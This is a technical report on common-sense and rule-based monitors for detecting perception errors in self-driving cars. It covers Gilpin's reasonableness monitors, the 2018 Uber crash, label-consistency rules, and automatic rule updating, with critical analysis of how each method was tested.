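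One of its rules does check the input. When the car reads a 35 mph speed limit as 85, the rule takes the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, unless the location is abnormal. If the reasonable speed for a city is 40 mph, the car keeps to 40 and the misread sign does no harm. But a 25 sign misread as 35 gets through, because 35 is below 40. On a motorway, a 65 sign misread as 25 would slow the car to 25. The rule also raises no alarm when the two numbers differ, so nobody would learn that the camera had misread a sign.

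The published tests give little evidence of how often the program is right. The researchers hand-annotated frames from KITTI, an older dataset of real driving, and timed the program on a laptop. City scenes took 413 milliseconds per frame on average and 873 at worst, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 12 m. The paper also reports correct decisions in every case where a learned system had failed, but does not give the number of cases.

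### How a reasonableness monitor reaches its verdict

A reasonableness monitor checks another program's output against common-sense facts and rules, and explains its verdict. *Reasonableness Monitors*, a 2018 abstract by Gilpin, sets out the underlying idea that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing, and that when it cannot, something has probably failed. The monitor doesn't need access to the internal workings of the program it checks, which is useful when that program is a neural network or a supplier's trade secret.

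Gilpin's 2020 thesis describes a monitor for perception in detail. Its input is a sentence about the scene, of the kind that image-captioning software produces. For "a mailbox crosses the street", it works as follows:

1. *Parse the sentence.* Standard language software tags each word as a noun, verb and so on. A set of patterns then picks out the actor ("a mailbox"), the verb ("crosses") and the object ("the street").
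2. *Reduce the verb to a primitive action.* Gilpin took a small set of physical actions from the linguist and AI researcher Roger Schank: ingesting, expelling, grasping, propelling and moving. Each has one or more "anchor" words in ConceptNet, such as "move" and "go" for moving. The program follows IsA links from the verb to the nearest anchor, and "cross" leads to moving.
3. *Put the actor and the object into categories.* These also have anchors in ConceptNet, including person, animal, plant, vehicle, weather and plain object. A mailbox is a plain object.
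4. *Test the constraints.* A table states which categories can perform each action and which can undergo it. Plain objects cannot move by themselves, so the sentence fails.
5. *Look for an excuse.* The program checks whether a phrase such as "in a storm" supplies an outside force. Here there is none.
6. *Explain the verdict.* The program turns the facts and constraints it used into an English explanation. For a moving laptop, the explanation is that a laptop "is an object that cannot move on its own".

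The main part of the constraint table is short enough to give here:

| Category | Can perform | Can undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All five actions | Grasping, moving, propelling |
| Animal | All five actions | Grasping, ingesting, moving, propelling |
| Vehicle | All five actions | Moving, propelling |
| Plant | None | Grasping, ingesting, moving, propelling |
| Plain object | Grasping | Grasping, ingesting, moving, propelling |
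| Weather | Propelling | None |

Gilpin's example "a man pushes the wind" fails the check because nothing can act on the weather. But the table is too coarse to exclude every absurdity. Taken literally, it allows a mailbox to grab a pedestrian and a lorry to eat a dog. More categories and more specific actions would close these gaps, but there would be more entries to write and check.

If the sentence is instead "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane", the program keeps the extra phrase as context and classifies a hurricane as something that can push objects. It then changes the action from moving to propelling, with the mailbox as the thing propelled. The table allows a mailbox to be propelled, so the program labels the sentence reasonable, in effect applying a default rule with an exception.

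Gilpin wrote the exception for hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods into the program by hand rather than drawing it from ConceptNet. Gilpin also added "eat" and "drink" by hand as anchors for "ingest", which has few links in ConceptNet. The monitor assumes the hurricane is real because the sentence it is checking mentions one. If a faulty network wrongly reported both the moving mailbox and the storm, the false storm would make the false mailbox report seem reasonable. Catching that would require a second source, such as a rain sensor, and Gilpin also built a system that joins monitors across several parts of a car.

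### From scene descriptions to driving plans

Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, extended the approach to the car's planned actions. The input is an action, such as stopping or turning, together with the state of the traffic light and any pedestrian in the way. The rules come from a driving manual instead of ConceptNet. According to Gilpin, a script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts handbook, and filtering reduced them to 90. If the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road, the monitor accepts a plan to wait and explains that green also means yielding to pedestrians.

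People can read such rules, so they can in principle check them, but errors are easy to overlook. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) includes a rule that declares the car in breach of a safe-driving policy when a pedestrian is in its path. The version printed in the thesis reverses the two outcomes, so a pedestrian in the path makes the car compliant and an empty road puts it in breach. This is probably a mistake in the printed listing, since the monitor gave the right verdicts in tests. The rule language would not have caught the mistake, because both versions are valid rules.

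### How well the monitor did

Gilpin tested the perception monitor on 100 hand-written descriptions, half of them reasonable and half unreasonable. It judged 82 correctly, as Gilpin and Kagal report. The thesis traces the 18 errors to their causes:

| Cause | Reasonable description flagged | Unreasonable description accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 8 | 6 |
| Parser | 2 | 2 |

The monitor caught 42 of the 50 unreasonable descriptions, a recall of 84%, and flagged 10 of the 50 reasonable ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Of its 18 errors, 14 came from the store of facts and four from the software that parsed the sentences.

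That false-alarm rate would be far too high on the road. A car that described its surroundings once a second would get about 12 false alarms a minute. If one description in 10,000 were really unreasonable, only about one flag in 2,400 would be correct. The monitor might do better on everyday scenes than on the test, because they mostly involve common things like cars and people, which are easy to categorise. Even so, the rate would have to fall by a factor of thousands before the monitor could be allowed to trigger braking.

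The monitor scored 100% on driving plans, but the test was much easier. It had 24 cases, covering every combination of four light states (red, yellow, green and none), three motions (forward, turning and stopping) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. With so few combinations, the rules can cover every one. Gilpin and Kagal acknowledge this, and expect that a working vehicle would need more complex rules and that accuracy might fall. Adding ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is a cyclist or a blocked lane, would turn 24 cases into 24,576. The test contained no case that the rules had not anticipated, so the perfect score shows only that the program applies its rules correctly.

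Gilpin also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). The average was 3.94. Explanations for verdicts of "reasonable" scored slightly higher than those for "unreasonable", but the difference was not statistically significant. Readable explanations help engineers trace a fault, but a convincing explanation can still rest on a false claim.

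### The hamburger that could walk

The clearest example of a false fact comes from the description "a hamburger crossing the street". The monitor accepted it, and its explanation was that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. The program had joined two ConceptNet links, "hamburger is food" and "food is animal".

Gilpin says the reasoning is sound but the judgement is wrong. The conclusion follows only if "food is animal" means that all food is an animal. Whoever contributed that fact may have meant that some food comes from animals, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion. ConceptNet's IsA links don't distinguish between these two meanings.

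If the monitor accepted only direct links, it would not classify a poodle as an animal unless ConceptNet linked the two words directly. A better repair for this case would be to add "food" as a category that cannot move and have the program prefer the nearest category. A hamburger is one link from "food" and two from "animal", so the monitor would flag it. Somebody would still have to notice each similar gap.

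Adding more facts would not solve the problem either. Once the program has chosen the primitive action, it accepts an actor if it finds any link to a permitted category, so extra links can turn an "unreasonable" verdict into a "reasonable" one but never the reverse. A larger graph would remove some of the eight false alarms caused by missing facts, but it would also create new routes like the one from hamburger to animal. Gilpin and Ilievski recommend combining several common-sense sources into one graph for richer knowledge, but with this kind of test, that would risk more misses.

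The verdict is also only yes or no. If the rules caught them at all, a mailbox that crosses the street and a parked car that appears a metre from its last position would both be "unreasonable", although the second is far more likely to be a small measurement error. Gilpin wanted to replace the verdict with a score and began to explore one based on GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how close they are. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. "Mailbox" and "street" may well be close because mailboxes stand on streets, but that doesn't show whether a mailbox can cross one.

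### Plausible descriptions that are false

A monitor of this kind does not use the image, so it cannot tell whether a reasonable description is true. If the car's vision system mistakes a person standing at the kerb for a mailbox, the monitor accepts "A mailbox stands beside the street" because that description is reasonable. It can flag the error only when the supposed mailbox moves into the road, and by then the car has lost several seconds in which it could have slowed down.

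Omissions are even worse. If the vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, the description might be "a car drives along an empty road", which breaks no constraint. The monitor can only catch errors that produce an absurd sentence, so it misses many dangerous ones.

Gilpin acknowledges this and notes that the monitor had not been validated on machine-written captions. Such captions often describe a sensible scene that differs from the one in the picture. The 50 unreasonable test sentences were all absurd by design, so the 84% recall applies only to absurd errors. The monitor's value on the road depends heavily on what share of a real vision system's errors are absurd, and that share is unknown.

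### Knowledge graphs made for driving

Since then, researchers have moved from general facts about words towards graphs of particular driving scenes. A scene graph records which objects are present and how they relate, such as a pedestrian in front of a bus. A system can judge these facts against general knowledge from a base like ConceptNet. *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding* (2020) describes an early scene graph built from nuScenes, with 850 driving scenes divided into 34,149 half-second steps. "Neuro-symbolic" systems combine neural networks with explicit facts or rules.

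*A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a system that learned patterns from a scene graph and used them to predict objects missing from a scene, with high accuracy. Researchers later added common-sense facts to the graph. Gilpin and Ilievski give an example of how such facts would help, in which a driver sees a skateboard roll into a residential street and expects a child to follow. Such a prediction is only an expectation, though it may be a reason for the car to look again. It is least likely to help with an object that rarely appears alongside others.

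Newer graphs contain measurements that a monitor could test directly. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (Nowara, Manzour and Elias, 2026) describes a graph that records each road user's motion and position relative to the car, and the risk implied by the time to collision. A monitor could read these from the graph without parsing an English sentence, which would avoid the kind of parser error that accounted for four of Gilpin's 18. The monitor would have to subtract the car's own motion, which the pipeline also takes as input, because every mailbox moves relative to a car that is driving past it. Nowara and colleagues offer the graph as a layer for later reasoning systems and do not use it to detect anomalies.

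Large collections of scene descriptions are also becoming available. *NeuroSymbEAD* (2026) provides captions for driving scenes, generated from explicit facts about each object's type, position and motion. The paper reports finding no earlier dataset of this type for outdoor driving in three dimensions. The dataset supplies the realistic descriptions that Gilpin lacked for testing, but testing a monitor would also require descriptions with known errors.

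Looking up facts quickly enough remains difficult. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, identifies the key challenge as finding the relevant facts while a system is running. *KLDrive* (2026) reduces a similar computational load within the scene graph. Because fifty objects form 1,225 pairs, the program stores each object's position, motion, label and confidence, and calculates relations between objects only when a question requires them. It also refines the car's detections before building the graph, since an error at that stage would affect every later answer.

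Writing the constraints may also become easier. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) presents software that turns written task descriptions into formal constraints. In one task, the program must check whether the tags on a single road user or traffic light in dashcam footage are consistent. The tags give its type, its location and what it is doing, so a traffic light tagged as overtaking would fail. The check needs no general store of facts about words, but it can only detect tags that contradict each other, so a cyclist consistently tagged as a pedestrian would pass.

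Most of these systems are designed to answer questions about a scene or prepare data for other programs, and their tests often leave out perception errors. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) answers clear questions by searching the graph and passes the rest to a language model. This made it more accurate and more efficient on questions about ten nuScenes scenes. But the test used perfect object labels, so it included no misread objects for the system to catch.

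*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses default rules about how other drivers behave to correct misread traffic lights in a simulator. It is a follow-up to AUTO-DISCERN from the same university.

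## Contradictions between sensors, labels and other drivers as evidence of error

Correcting a misread traffic light by watching other drivers is a form of consistency checking, in which a program compares two outputs and raises an alarm if they cannot both be true. If a camera network reports a green light while a stream of cars crosses the junction from the side, one of the two observations is probably wrong. The program can detect this without a rule describing the cause, such as sun glare or a broken lamp.

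A contradiction does not show which output is wrong, so the program needs another basis for choosing between them. The method also works only if the outputs tend to fail separately. If two networks each misread 5% of signs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of signs, and comparing them can expose most of the other errors. The comparison exposes nothing if they always make matching errors on the same signs.

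### Disagreement between a car's subsystems

Gilpin applied this idea to a whole car in a system called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE). The thesis models a simplified car with three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers the brakes, steering and power. Each has its own reasonableness monitor, and ADE combines them in three steps:

1. It translates each subsystem's output into a description in a shared vocabulary. A cloud of laser points might become "large object, moving".
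2. Each monitor judges its description reasonable or unreasonable and lists its reasons.
3. A program called the explanation synthesizer compares the reasons. If they conflict, it decides which subsystem to trust and which to discount.

The synthesizer decides by a list of priorities, which runs from passenger safety through the passengers' feeling of safety and their comfort to efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. A passenger counts as safe between two moments if the car keeps the same speed and direction and no object is a threat at either moment. The definition of a threat is short:

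threat(x) ⇔ moving(x) ∧ near(x) ∧ large(x)

The rule does not use the object's label, so it applies equally to a bicycle, a cow and something the car cannot identify. But it also ignores where the object is heading, so on a busy road it counts every car in the next lane as a threat. It does not count a lorry parked across the lane as a threat, because the lorry isn't moving, and a car driving steadily towards the lorry would satisfy the condition for passenger safety as printed.

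### The 2018 Uber crash

Gilpin tested ADE on a simulation of the first reported case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Investigators at the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian:

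| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
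| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It therefore treated the woman as stationary after most label changes, and never used her steady walk across the road to predict her path.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software was also not designed to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

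The car also came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which could have contradicted Uber's software but switched off whenever that software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. One reason for switching it off was that the brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands from the two systems. A priority list like Gilpin's is meant to settle that kind of conflict.

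Gilpin recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulator could not model a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand and set the vision labels to alternate between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The vision monitor flagged these labels as unreasonable. The lidar monitor passed the lidar's report of a large moving object as reasonable, and the tactics monitor did not flag the car for driving fast in a straight line. The synthesizer applied the threat rule to the lidar object, discounted the vision system and recommended that the car veer and slow down.

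In the real crash, according to the NTSB, the first label came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar, so trusting lidar over vision would not have resolved the conflict. The only consistent fact was that something was there. ADE could in principle keep that fact and discount the label, but the threat rule also requires the object to be moving, and Uber's software kept losing track of the motion. The rule would have worked only if the software had kept the object's past positions each time the label changed. Uber changed its software to do this after the crash.

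A simpler check, that an object should not keep changing type, could have used data the car already had. The label changed for the third time about 3.8 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 70 m away. Within the software's braking limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop. However, we cannot tell from one crash how often labels change repeatedly for harmless objects. If this is common, a car that braked whenever an object's label changed for the third time would produce the false alarms that Uber was trying to suppress.

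### Errors inserted into nuScenes

Public driving datasets are carefully cleaned, so they contain few errors for a monitor to find. Gilpin added errors to a small version of nuScenes with 18,538 labelled objects. In each frame, a program corrupted half of the objects by swapping the label for another or by adding up to two standard deviations to the object's size. When the program relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, ADE flagged the object as too tall for a cone.

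Gilpin compared three ways of handling disagreements and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem's errors, without reconciling them | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always trust the same subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

These are shares of all objects, and half of the objects were corrupted, so the version with the safety priority caught about 97% of the errors and flagged about 10% of the correct objects. At these rates, if only one object in 10,000 were wrong, about one flag in 1,000 would mark a real error.

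The inserted errors were also unlike those of a real vision system. A random swap can relabel an adult as a traffic cone, but a camera network is more likely to confuse things that look alike, such as a van and a small lorry, and their sizes may be too similar to reveal the mistake. The program corrupted labels and sizes that people had already checked, so the test did not include cases where fog or darkness misleads several sensors at once. Some of the size errors, however, were harder to detect than they needed to be, because a slightly enlarged car still looks like a car. Gilpin reports that misses and false alarms almost disappear when the size errors are much larger.

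Contradictions are harder to reconcile when several accounts of a scene are reasonable. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin suggests simulating what would happen under each account and giving less weight to assumptions that lead to danger. If a shape on the road could be either a plastic bag or a rock, this method would favour treating it as a rock. This is cautious, but the car would often brake unnecessarily for plastic bags.

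### Labels that exclude each other

The labels that a single network gives an object can contradict each other. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues studied this in *ROAD-R* (2022), using 22 videos of road scenes, each about eight minutes long. Every road user and traffic light in the videos has a box with labels for its type, action and location, chosen from a list of 41. The researchers wrote 243 rules about which labels can go together, 214 of which exclude a pair of labels, such as "red light" and "green light". Others limit an action to the types of road user that can perform it, so anything labelled as crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives the example that a traffic light cannot turn left. Together, the 243 rules allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible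 label combinations.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every label in the dataset obeyed. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often don't. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time. Checking the labels against this rule had revealed mistakes by human labellers, but the researchers wanted the dataset to stay compatible with its earlier version.

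They then tested six neural networks, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six networks sometimes labelled a light as both red and green. But most of the violations may have been missing labels rather than absurd ones. One rule requires every box to have a type, and another requires every box except a traffic light to have a location. A box with no confident labels therefore breaks exactly two rules, and most predictions broke about two. The share of predictions with a violation also rose to 99% when the researchers counted only labels with a confidence above 0.9, which would leave more boxes without labels.

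When nine in ten predictions break a rule, rule violations cannot pick out anomalies. Giunchiglia and colleagues instead used the rules to correct the networks' predictions. One program changed as few labels as possible until every rule held. This took around a millisecond, but the changes made all six networks slightly less accurate. If a light is labelled both red and green, removing either label resolves the contradiction, so the program may remove the correct one.

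Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when the program accounted for how reliable the network usually was on each label. The best version also penalised rule violations during training. Its predictions never broke a rule, but it raised that network's score only from 30.8 to 31.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Signs with the wrong colour or shape

Contradictions between labels can also reveal that an image is unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) trained separate networks to recognise the class, colour and shape of German traffic signs. Each of the 43 classes has a rule specifying its colour and shape. A stop sign, for example, must be a red octagon. Only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of class, colour and shape are valid. Nobody had to label the colours and shapes by hand, because they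 follow from the class of sign.

They tested whether the rules could separate real signs from unrelated images, such as textures and photographs of other scenes. For comparison, they used a learned score based on how confident the three networks were:

| Detector | AUC | Real signs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 100% |
| Learned score alone | 99.77% | 0.99% |
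| Rules and learned score | 99.85% | 0.60% |

The rules give only a yes-or-no verdict, and for such a detector the AUC has a simple form:

AUC = (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2

An AUC of 86.1% therefore means that recall was 72 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. If the rules flagged few real signs, they missed roughly a quarter of the unrelated images. Only one combination in 40 is valid, so random guesses would have passed the rules far less often. The three networks evidently made related mistakes. For instance, one unrelated image was classified as a "keep left" sign with 96% confidence, and the other two networks predicted a blue circle, which is correct for that sign.

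The rules did better on an image that the class network labelled a priority-road sign with 100% confidence, because priority-road signs are yellow and the colour network classified this one as red. They also flagged a partly hidden sign that the class network had misclassified as "keep right", because the other networks correctly detected a yellow square. The test counts the second case as a false alarm because the sign was real, but the warning would be useful in a car, so the figures understate the value of the rules for driving.

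Adding more labels does not always help, because each extra network is another source of error. If eight networks are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all eight are right only 66% of the time. One test used eight networks on photographs of primates, and adding the rules lowered the AUC from 95.9% to 92.2%. In nearly half of the primate photographs that the rules wrongly rejected, the class network had misidentified the species.

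Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, made the rules less strict by giving each one a weight learned from data. A violation then raises the anomaly score by that weight, which was about 4.9 for the stop-sign rule, instead of automatically marking the input as an anomaly. The weights made almost no difference for traffic signs because the rules have few exceptions. They helped much more with photographs of faces, where a rule might link grey hair to age, and raised the AUC of the rules alone from 51% to 84%.

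The same researchers tested class, colour and shape networks that share most of their parts, which saves computing power but makes their errors more alike. The AUC of the strict rules alone fell from 86% to 48%, slightly worse than chance. The combination of strict rules and learned score fell to 57%, although the learned score alone reached 99%. If the shared errors had only made unrelated images look consistent, the combination would have stayed close to 99%, so the rules must also have flagged many real signs, probably because the shared network was bad at judging colour or shape. The weighted version, which could not reject an image on the rules alone, kept an AUC of 98.9% when combined with the learned score.

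### What other drivers' behaviour implies

Other drivers are a useful second source because they look at the road with their own eyes. Kimbrell and colleagues wrote rules that infer the state of a traffic light, or the presence of a hidden obstacle, from what nearby vehicles do. In simplified form:

- The light is red if the vehicle in front is standing at it.
- The light is red if a group of vehicles that does not include the car is crossing the junction.
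- There is an obstacle ahead if a group of vehicles changes lane in the same place, unless a junction or a known obstacle explains it.

The obstacle rule does not specify what the obstacle is, so it could work for a mattress, a deer or a hole in the road. A "group" can be just two vehicles that do the same thing near each other within 20 seconds.

The researchers tested the rules in CARLA, in four simulated towns with 100 or 200 other vehicles. One network used images from six cameras to draw an overhead map of the surroundings, and another classified what each vehicle on the map was doing. A third network used the front camera to decide whether the car faced a red light. When this network and the rules disagreed, the system followed the rules.

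The table gives the accuracy in each recording. The last column, which follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall, shows how often the light was red:

| Recording | Camera network alone | With the rules | Frames with a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 48% | 95% | 56% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76% | 84% | 24% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24% | 67% | 78% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 51% | 84% | 50% |
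| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 41% | 55% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 26% | 81% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35% | 41% | 68% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 63% | 69% | 32% |

The paper reports 85% for the first recording with the rules, but its precision and recall for that recording imply 95%, so the 85% is probably a typo.

The rules helped in every recording, but the camera network was very poor to begin with. It was right less than half the time in five of the eight recordings, partly because the researchers had added bad weather. In three recordings, a program that always answered "red" would have beaten both the network and the full system.

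The rules are also unlikely to help a good camera network. Because the answer is either red or not red, following the rules whenever the two disagree means ignoring the camera wherever the rules apply. Kimbrell and colleagues put the rules' accuracy at 70% to 95%, so overriding a camera network that was right 99% of the time would make the car worse at reading lights. In that case, the gentler options they mention, such as issuing a warning or having the network look again, would make more sense.

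For hidden obstacles, the system scored 100% in all four recordings, while the camera-based system alone found the obstacle in 23% to 93% of frames. But every frame contained an obstacle, so a program that always reported one would also have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms. Every recording also contained a group of vehicles changing lane. In real traffic, false alarms would probably be common, since drivers also change lane together before an exit or where a lane ends.

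### Reasoning only when perception is uncertain

Kimbrell and colleagues also built a version that applies the rules only when the networks are uncertain, which saves computing time and leaves confident readings unchanged. For traffic lights, they added noise to the network and measured how ambiguous each image was to it. The system used the rules when this measure passed a threshold based on its average over the whole recording. A car on the road would have to estimate that average in advance. Accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%.

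The obstacles were animals that the network had never encountered in training. The system measured how unfamiliar each scene was to the network and used the rules when the scene was unfamiliar enough. The network alone detected none of the animals, while the full system detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in the other, without false alarms. Overall accuracy rose only from about 93% to 95% in one town and from 94% to 96% in the other, because few frames contained an animal. This test is more realistic than the one with an obstacle in every frame, but the system still missed the animals in about two thirds of the relevant frames.

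A network can be wrong without being uncertain. One network classified an unrelated image as a priority-road sign with 100% confidence, so a system that runs the rules only when the network is uncertain would never have checked that answer. Running the rules all the time avoids this problem, but the rules can then overrule correct readings.

### When the sources share an error or the other drivers are wrong

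The rules about other drivers rely on the car's own cameras to locate those drivers. If rain on the lenses hides both the traffic light and the cross traffic, the system has no contradiction to detect. Lidar or radar could provide a more independent view of the vehicles, although the Uber crash shows that lidar can produce unstable labels too.

Other drivers also make mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' recordings from Chinese intersections, about 4.2% of vehicles ran a red light. If drivers did this independently, two in a row would do so only about 0.2% of the time, but a driver who follows another through a red light is not acting independently. A broken-down car at a green light causes the opposite error, because under the rule about the vehicle in front, a stopped car counts as evidence of a red light. If the surrounding vehicles are automated and run the same software, they may misread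 the same light, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single reading.

Evidence from other drivers also tends to arrive late. The researchers left out the first few frames after a light turned green because the other vehicles needed time to react. The obstacle rule needs at least two vehicles to have already changed lanes, so it cannot help the first car to reach the obstacle or a car alone on the road at night.

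## How a rule set is updated when anomalies recur

When a car keeps logging violations of the same rule, the rule itself may be wrong. Suppose a rule requires traffic lights to go from green to yellow to red, and the car logs several lights that go straight from green to red. Rule updating means adding, changing or withdrawing rules in response to such a log. Here there are three ways to do it:

- *Add a rule after repetition.* Once the log contains enough cases, the program writes a rule that accepts red directly after green.
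- *Ask a person about chosen cases.* The program picks a case and asks someone, such as a traffic engineer, whether the light is working properly. This is active learning in the strict sense, in which the learner chooses which cases a person should label.
- *Add an exception.* The rule against skipping yellow stays in force, but not under a stated condition, such as at one listed junction.

Adding a rule after repetition is the easiest to automate because it needs no person and no information beyond the log.

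### A model car and coloured cones

Chen tried this in 2019 with a radio-controlled car that carried a lidar, a stereo camera and a small computer. Gilpin developed the work further in the 2020 thesis. Red, yellow and green cones stood four feet apart in a laboratory basement, each representing one state of a traffic light, so driving past a row of them imitated watching a light change. The software processed five images a second and found the cones by their colour. At the end of each simulated light, the operator released a button on a game controller, and the program cleared its list of colours.

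The normal changes were red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. The program that updated the rules worked as follows:

1. *Log the violation.* The car recorded each cone's colour and position, its own position and the time. If a change broke the rules, it added an explanation such as "red appeared after green".
2. *Score the wording.* A sentiment tool rated the explanation from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Only explanations with a neutral or positive score could become rules.
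3. *Look for repeats.* An error that occurred once counted as an exception and changed nothing. Two similar errors were enough for a new rule.
4. *Find a linking word.* The program searched the explanation for words such as "before", "after" or "because" and split the text there, which gave (red, after, green).
5. *Write the rule.* It turned these three parts into a rule and added it to the file used by the reasonableness monitor.

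Gilpin tested 15 sequences of cones and ran each one three times, for a total of 45 runs:

| Sequences | What they contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Normal changes | No new rule |
| 5 | Errors inserted on purpose | Treated as exceptions, no new rule |
| 5 | The same error more than once | New rule |

These were the intended results. The car sometimes detected the same cone twice, but this was harmless because a light can show the same colour when observed twice in a row.

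The test was easy, however. "Red appeared after green" and most of the other explanations had a sentiment score of 0, so the sentiment step probably blocked nothing. The second group differed from the third in whether an error recurred within a single log. The experiment shows that the program could count errors and write a rule in the right format, but not that the new rules were good.

### What the program learned to accept

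In the published example, the learned rule accepts red directly after green. The accompanying text describes this transition as green after yellow, but the log and the rule both show red after green. The two errors that led to the rule were 46 seconds apart.

A traffic light that skips yellow gives drivers no time to stop, so it is probably faulty. But the light may be fine, and the camera may have missed the yellow. If low sun caused the error, it could recur at the same junction every clear evening. After the second evening, the program would accept the pattern as normal and stop raising the alarm that could have led an engineer to check the camera.

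Three colours allow six changes from one colour to another, and the original rules accept three of them. If each of the other three occurs twice, the program will accept all six, and the monitor will no longer be able to detect any error in the order of the lights. Gilpin says the method can also withdraw rules, but the experiment tested only additions.

Another problem with the printed rule is its "else" branch, which marks a cone as breaking the learned policy whenever red has *not* followed green. Taken literally, this branch marks every normal light as breaking the new policy. The monitor would need to give the original rules priority to avoid repeated false alarms.

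The sentiment score is meant to keep bad behaviour out of the rules. Gilpin's own examples show why it can't:

| Explanation | Score | Fit to become a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" | 3 | Yes |
| "I saw a yellow light and nothing bad happened" | −3 | No |
| "I saw another speeding car" | 0 | Yes |
| "I saw a car run a red light" | 0 | Yes |

The first two scores are reversed because the tool rates "good" and "bad" but ignores "nothing". The other two sentences describe traffic offences in neutral words. Neither would produce a rule, because they contain no linking word. But "a car drove on after red" describes the same offence and would probably pass both steps.

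Gilpin gives the example of a car that repeatedly sees ambulances and other emergency vehicles drive through red lights. The car should not infer that it may do so too, but the program does not account for who broke the rule. Gilpin concludes that a person would have to verify the updates in real driving.

Repetition does not show that something is allowed, so a better sentiment tool would not solve this. Most drivers on the congested Chinese motorways that Yu and colleagues recorded broke the rule on following distance, so a program that turned repeated violations into permissions would have dropped that rule almost immediately.

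### Why this is not active learning

Chen's system processed every error in the log and used counts to determine whether an error was really acceptable. Bastola and colleagues describe the system as updating its rules "in an active learning fashion", but this is not active learning in the strict sense, because the program did not select cases for a person to label and received no human feedback on whether a logged error was acceptable.

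The difference matters because "active learning" suggests that a person approved each new rule. The human check that Gilpin recommends would bring the system closer to active learning, especially if the program selected the most doubtful rules for review first.

### How much a second sighting proves

Repetition is still evidence, and we can estimate how strong it is. Suppose a car sees a signal pattern that its rules don't allow. The pattern may be a local convention that the rule writers didn't know about, or it may be a fault. Before looking at the evidence, we put the odds of a convention at 1 to 99. We also assume that seeing the pattern at a junction is 500 times likelier if it is a convention than if it is a fault. These numbers are only illustrative. For n independent junctions:

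odds of a convention = (1/99) × 500ⁿ

| Independent junctions with the pattern | Odds of a convention | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | About 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 2 | About 2,500 to 1 | 99.96% |

Seeing the pattern at a second junction greatly raises the odds that it isn't a fault. Repeat visits to the same junction don't change the odds, because a faulty light would keep showing the pattern until someone repaired it. After ten visits to one junction, the odds are still 5 to 1, so a program that accepted the pattern would have a one-in-six chance of accepting a fault.

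The cone program did not make this distinction. Its log recorded every cone's position, so it could have counted separate lights, but it did not use the surroundings to decide whether to write a rule.

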